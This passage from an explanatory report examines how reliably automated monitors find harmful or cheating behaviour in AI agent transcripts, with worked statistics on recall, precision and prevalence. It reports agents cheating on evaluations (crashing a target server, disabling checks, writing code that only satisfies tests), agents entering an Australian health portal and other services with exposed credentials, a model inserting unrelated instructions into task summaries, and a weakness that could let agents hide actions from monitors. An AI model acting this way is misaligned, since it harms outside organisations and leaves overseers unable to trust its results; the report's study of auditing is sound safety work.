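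To save tokens, they also used a set of fixed rules to choose which actions the model reads. A second copy of the model rewrote the rules and the audit prompt over five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms. The tuned version flagged 59 of the unsafe runs (72.8%) and 4 of the safe ones (5.9%), using under a third of the tokens.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied office assistants that remember earlier emails and may reveal one person's details to another. A judge built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked the assistants' replies, and a human annotator checked 855 of its verdicts. The judge found 61 of the 62 replies that breached confidentiality (recall 0.98) but wrongly reported a breach in 95 others (precision 0.39). Across all kinds of violation, the judge and the annotator disagreed most often because the judge flagged normal office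 work. In 31 cases, the judge cited information that the reply didn't contain.

The refusal scanner built by Dubois and colleagues has the highest score, an F1 of 0.998, so its precision and recall were both at least 0.996. It isn't clear which model produced this score. In their guide, they say they validated the scanner with GPT-5, but in the next sentence they attribute the score to Sonnet 4. This matters for reusing the scanner because they advise validating the whole setup again after a change of model. They had one researcher label the samples because they considered refusals fairly objective.

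Automatic judges can have low recall even when they judge single replies instead of long runs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automatic judges on 596 replies to harmful requests, using the majority verdict of three people as the label. A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.97, while three small chat models given a short prompt had recalls of 0.06, 0.17 and 0.65. Gao didn't tune the prompt, so better wording might have raised their recall.

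The table includes some figures calculated from the published results.

| Test | Unit | Source of labels | Prevalence | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, R-Judge | Agent record | Benchmark's labels | About 50% | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0% to 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, every action | Run | Rule-based checker and GPT-4.1, where they agree | 54% | 0.81 | 0.89 | 11.8% |
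| Zhang and colleagues, tuned gate | Run | Same | 54% | 0.73 | 0.94 | 5.9% |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, confidentiality | One reply | Human annotator | 7% | 0.98 | 0.39 | 12.0% |
| Dubois and colleagues, refusals | Transcript | One researcher | Not given | At least 0.996 | At least 0.996 | Not given |
| Gao, trained classifier | One reply | Majority of three people | 45% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 16% |
| Gao, three chat models | One reply | Same | 45% | 0.06 to 0.65 | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.6% to 13% |

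### Why the table is not a ranking

Most of the difference between the memory judge's precision of 0.39 and the 0.89 of the audit that read every action comes from prevalence. The two have nearly the same false alarm rate. If 54% of the replies had breached confidentiality, the memory judge's precision would have been about 0.91.

The audits were also tested on very different tasks. Deciding whether an agent refused a puzzle is easier than deciding whether any of its actions was unsafe. The OpenAgentSafety runs were short, averaging about eight audited actions each, so audit scores on them are weak evidence about runs of several hundred steps.

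The selection of runs probably raised the OpenAgentSafety scores. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which the benchmark's two sets of labels agreed, and they dropped runs in which the agent attempted something unsafe but didn't complete it. That left 303 runs from 145 of the benchmark's 356 tasks, and the final test used about half of those runs. The dropped runs likely include many of the hardest to judge.

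Some of the detections in that test came from Anthropic's safety filters rather than the model's judgement. The filters rejected a few of the audit requests, apparently because the transcripts contained harmful material, and the researchers counted each rejection as a flag. Of the tuned gate's 59 correct flags, 14 depended entirely on a rejection. Without those 14, the gate's recall could be as low as 0.56. Sending rejected transcripts to a reviewer is sensible, but a company that used a different model, or the same model after a change to its filters, might not get those 14 flags.

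Even the two audits of the same runs are hard to rank. The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the gated audit missed, and missed three that the gated audit caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. Which audit has higher recall also depends on the flagging rule. If three suspicious ratings are no longer enough to flag a run, recall is 0.62 for the full audit and 0.63 for the gated one.

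### Precision at a different prevalence

If recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, we can calculate precision for any prevalence. Suppose a collection has N transcripts and a share π of them are harmful. An audit with recall R and false alarm rate f then flags R × π × N harmful transcripts and f × (1 − π) × N harmless ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels out:

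precision = Rπ / (Rπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies this to 10,000 transcripts, with a recall of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.02.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 0.04 |

The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

correct flags / false flags = (R / f) × (π / (1 − π))

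R/f is the factor by which a flag raises the odds that a transcript is harmful. It is 40 in the example above, but only about 7 for the full OpenAgentSafety audit, 12 for the tuned gate and 8 for the memory judge. If one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, these three would have precisions of about 0.7%, 1.2% and 0.8%. Even with the tuned gate, reviewers would read about 80 false flags for each correct one.

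The tuned gate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.07% for half of its flags to be correct at that prevalence. The test had only 68 safe runs, too few to confirm such a low rate. Even if the gate had flagged none of them, the true rate could still have been as high as 4%.

The formula gives the wrong answer if the false alarm rate changes along with prevalence. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested their judge on replies from an invented medical practice, an invented university registrar's office and a real mailbox from Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. For violations of any kind, the published figures imply the following:

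| Collection | Prevalence | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice | 25% | 17% | 0.67 |
| Registrar | 21% | 29% | 0.47 |
| Enron | 10% | 1% | 0.90 |

Enron had the lowest prevalence but the highest precision. With the judge's pooled false alarm rate of 16.5%, the formula predicts a precision of only about 0.39 for Enron. The judge often mistook routine medical and university work for violations but rarely made that mistake with Enron's emails, and nobody could have known that without checking some of the emails.

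### Why recall changes too

Overall recall is the average of the recall for each kind of harm, weighted by how common that kind is in the collection. The memory judge identified 98% of confidentiality breaches, 86% of cases where the assistant exceeded its authority and 75% of inappropriate replies, though there were only 16 inappropriate replies. Its overall recall would therefore be lower on a collection with a smaller share of confidentiality breaches, even if it found each kind of harm at the same rate.

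Subtler harm also lowers recall. METR's MALT dataset, published in October 2025, collects natural and prompted examples of agents undermining evaluations. Some of these involve reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Dubois and colleagues cite MALT as evidence that monitors show promise on explicit signs of reward hacking, but that their effectiveness varies and subtler signs may be harder to detect. A monitor tested mostly on agents that announce their shortcuts may do much worse on agents that don't.

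In five of the ten runs that only the full OpenAgentSafety audit caught, the gate had skipped the action that revealed the harm. One was a Python call that wasn't on the gate's keyword list. Two were browser clicks, which the log recorded by element number instead of button text, so the rules couldn't identify what the agent had clicked. A company that adds a tool without updating its monitor may create the same gap.

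The gate's scores also varied between groups of runs from the same benchmark:

| Runs | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Used for tuning | 0.95 | 7.5% |
| Validation | 0.78 | 24.2% |
| Final test, on new tasks | 0.73 | 5.9% |

Most of the validation tasks had also appeared in the tuning runs, but with different agents. Recall still fell by 17 points and the false alarm rate tripled. The researchers link the false alarms to safe runs that were repeatedly rated suspicious. The validation group had only 33 safe runs, so chance may also have contributed to the higher false alarm rate.

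An auditor's recall can change with the standard, even on the same transcripts. Luo and colleagues also built ASSEBench, a benchmark in which the same 1,476 records have separate labels for a strict and a lenient standard. An auditor that gives identical answers both times can have a different recall under each standard. A company that tightens its rules would have to relabel its test transcripts before it could say whether its audit had improved.

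What needs measuring again depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Harm becomes rarer, but the transcripts are otherwise similar | Prevalence, from which precision follows |
| New kinds of harm, or subtler ones | Recall, on examples of the new harm |
| New tools, tasks or agents | Recall and the false alarm rate |
| A new monitor model or prompt | Recall, the false alarm rate and the number of refusals |
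| A new safety rule | The labels first, then everything else |

Recall is usually the hardest of these to measure because it needs harmful examples. If recall is 0.8, measuring it with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 64 harmful examples. Harmless examples are easier to get when harm is rare, since nearly every transcript in a random sample is harmless. The share of transcripts flagged also provides a check on the false alarm rate with no extra work. If an audit flags 2.5% of a new collection and harm is rare, its false alarm rate there can't be much above 2.5%, because all the false alarms are among those flags.

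### From the flagged share to the true prevalence

Sometimes a team wants to know how common harm is but has no time to read the flags. The flagged share alone is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening in 1978. The flagged share q is the sum of correct and false flags:

q = Rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

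π = (q − f) / (R − f)

Suppose an audit with a recall of 0.8 flags 2.5% of transcripts. The estimate depends heavily on its false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.27% |
| 2.0% | 0.64% |
| 2.5% | 0% |
| 3.0% | −0.65% |

About a fifth of the flags in the second row are correct, and all of the flags in the third are false alarms. The last row gives a negative result, which cannot be correct. A team that gets one has reason to suspect that its false alarm rate came from a different kind of transcript, although chance can also produce a negative result.

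Errors in recall matter less here. With a false alarm rate of 2%, lowering the recall from 0.8 to 0.6 only raises the estimate from 0.64% to 0.86%.

Suppose the team estimated the 2% false alarm rate from 1,000 harmless transcripts and the recall of 0.8 from 100 harmful ones, and the audit has now flagged 250 of 10,000 transcripts. The 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, which would allow any prevalence from zero to 1.6%. The estimated prevalence has a standard error of 0.60 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false alarm rate, so testing the audit on 10,000 harmless transcripts instead of 1,000 would cut the standard error to 0.27 points. Adding harmful examples would make almost no difference.

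Using error rates from the wrong collection can make the corrected estimate wrong. The judge flagged 20 of the 186 Enron replies, or 10.8%. With the 17% false alarm rate from the medical practice, the correction gives a negative number, which a team would probably report as zero, although the annotator found violations in about 10% of the replies.

If reviewers can read the flags, they don't need the false alarm rate to estimate prevalence. In the example with a prevalence of 0.64%, they would read 250 flags and confirm about 51. Dividing 51 by the recall of 0.8 gives about 64 harmful transcripts in 10,000, which matches the 0.64%. This estimate still depends on the recall being right for the new collection.

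### CAISI's search for cheating

Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. In 2025 they published the results of searching CAISI's old evaluation transcripts for agents that had solved a task by cheating, for example by looking up the answer online or disabling the check they were supposed to satisfy.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three models read each transcript. They received a list of known ways to cheat on the transcript's benchmark, an "other" category, and the task's intended solution, which auditors of ordinary agent work rarely have. Each model rated its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept findings with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

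The search found successful cheating in 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a particular software flaw. Some agents instead overloaded the server until it crashed. On two other benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each kind of successful cheating occurred in 0.3% of runs or less. Failed attempts were much more common.

Hamin and Edelman rightly call these percentages lower bounds, because people had removed the false findings but nobody had measured how many cases the models missed. The true figure for CVE-Bench would be 6.0% if recall was 0.8, and 9.6% if recall was 0.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the same reason for treating its own 2026 figures on cheating as lower bounds.

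Averaging the three models' scores may have added to the misses. If CAISI counted a model that reported nothing as zero, a case that only one model flagged would average at most 3.3, even at full confidence, and CAISI would have missed it.

An audit's count can be a lower bound, an upper bound, or neither. Al-Tawaha and colleagues call their violation rates upper bounds because their judge missed almost no violations and they left its false alarms in the main results. A count with both false findings and misses could be too high or too low.

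### When an audit finds nothing

CAISI found no successful cheating by GPT-5 in its 498 runs on SWE-bench Verified. If the audit had perfect recall, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. With imperfect recall, each run has a probability of only R × π of producing a confirmed finding, so the probability of finding nothing in N runs is

(1 − Rπ)ᴺ

This falls to 5% when π is about

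3 / (R × N)

GPT-5 could have cheated successfully in up to 1.2% of such runs if recall was 0.5, or up to 3% if recall was 0.2. The search found that o4-mini passed by writing code that only satisfied the tests in five of its 498 runs, about 1%. Finding no successful cheating by GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that it cheated less than o4-mini, unless recall was high for both.

That limit applies to the rate at which an agent does harm, including in future runs. A company may only want to know how many harmful transcripts remain in the collection it has already audited. If there are D of them and the audit misses each one independently, it misses them all with probability (1 − R)ᴰ. The largest D for which that probability is at least 5% is the limit:

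| Recall of the whole audit | Harmful transcripts that could remain | Upper limit on prevalence, from 10,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.06% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.12% |
| 0.10 | 28 | 0.30% |

The middle column doesn't depend on how many transcripts the audit covered. Searching ten times as many transcripts gives a better estimate of the agent's general behaviour, but it doesn't make the search better at finding what is in them.

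Calculating either limit requires the audit's recall for the kind of harm in question, and tests with planted actions measure recall only for the harms that were planted. Using the lower end of the recall's confidence interval is also safer than using the estimate itself.

### OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases in which its agents had gone too far. In one case, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an agent looking for figures on public drug spending got into an Australian government health portal without permission on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

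Newmoney's *AI agents* reports that the review uses AI to search the records month by month and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI expects the months-long review to find more cases.

The published numbers have risen as the review has continued. An early version of OpenAI's page about the attack mentioned four accounts on other services that its models had entered with exposed credentials. In mid-September, the company described six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). In October, it disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but hadn't discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

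These numbers don't form a trend, because some count accounts, some count incidents and others count organisations. A single incident can also be large. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes one in which a model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 task summaries.

On 23 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) still gave the number of organisations as more than 100. The number could have grown a good deal and still fit that description. Zahn's article mentions four Australian government bodies among those notified by 26 September, and Newmoney later reported a notice about a sixth Australian government website.

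The count is a lower bound on the number of organisations that OpenAI would notify if it knew everything its agents had done, because the review isn't finished and can miss cases in the records already searched. The search focuses on agents that handled passwords, access rights and other credentials, so it may be worse at finding harm that involved none of these.

Problems with OpenAI's existing alerts suggest another source of misses. Mediafax reports that the monitoring system gave some cases of outside access a lower severity than OpenAI expected. In others, the agent's requests to an outside service went through, but the attempt was assumed to have failed because the agent didn't get the information it wanted. If the review relies on the same assumption, it will dismiss these cases again.

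Some actions may not be visible to the monitors. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. The finding doesn't show that any agent did so. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

OpenAI notifies an organisation when an agent's activity points to a possible security gap, even if it is unclear whether the information was public. Some of the notified organisations may have had no breach, so the number notified isn't a lower bound on the number of break-ins. OpenAI hasn't published how many had no breach.

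OpenAI also reported that its review had "to date" found nothing else as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. If the review had covered half of the relevant records by then, with a recall of 0.5 on those, its overall recall would be 0.25, and it could have missed as many as ten such attacks. Ten is hard to believe, because the victims would probably have noticed attacks on that scale. Victims are less likely to notice quieter intrusions, such as the one involving the Australian portal, which OpenAI itself took nearly eight weeks to find.

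In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had independently traced the agents to 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents had made nearly 30 edits. OpenAI could roughly estimate its recall for activity that leaves public traces by checking how many of those 12 were already on its own list. If nine were, for instance, the estimate would be 0.75, with a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.95. Outsiders can't make this comparison because OpenAI notifies organisations privately and hasn't published the full list.
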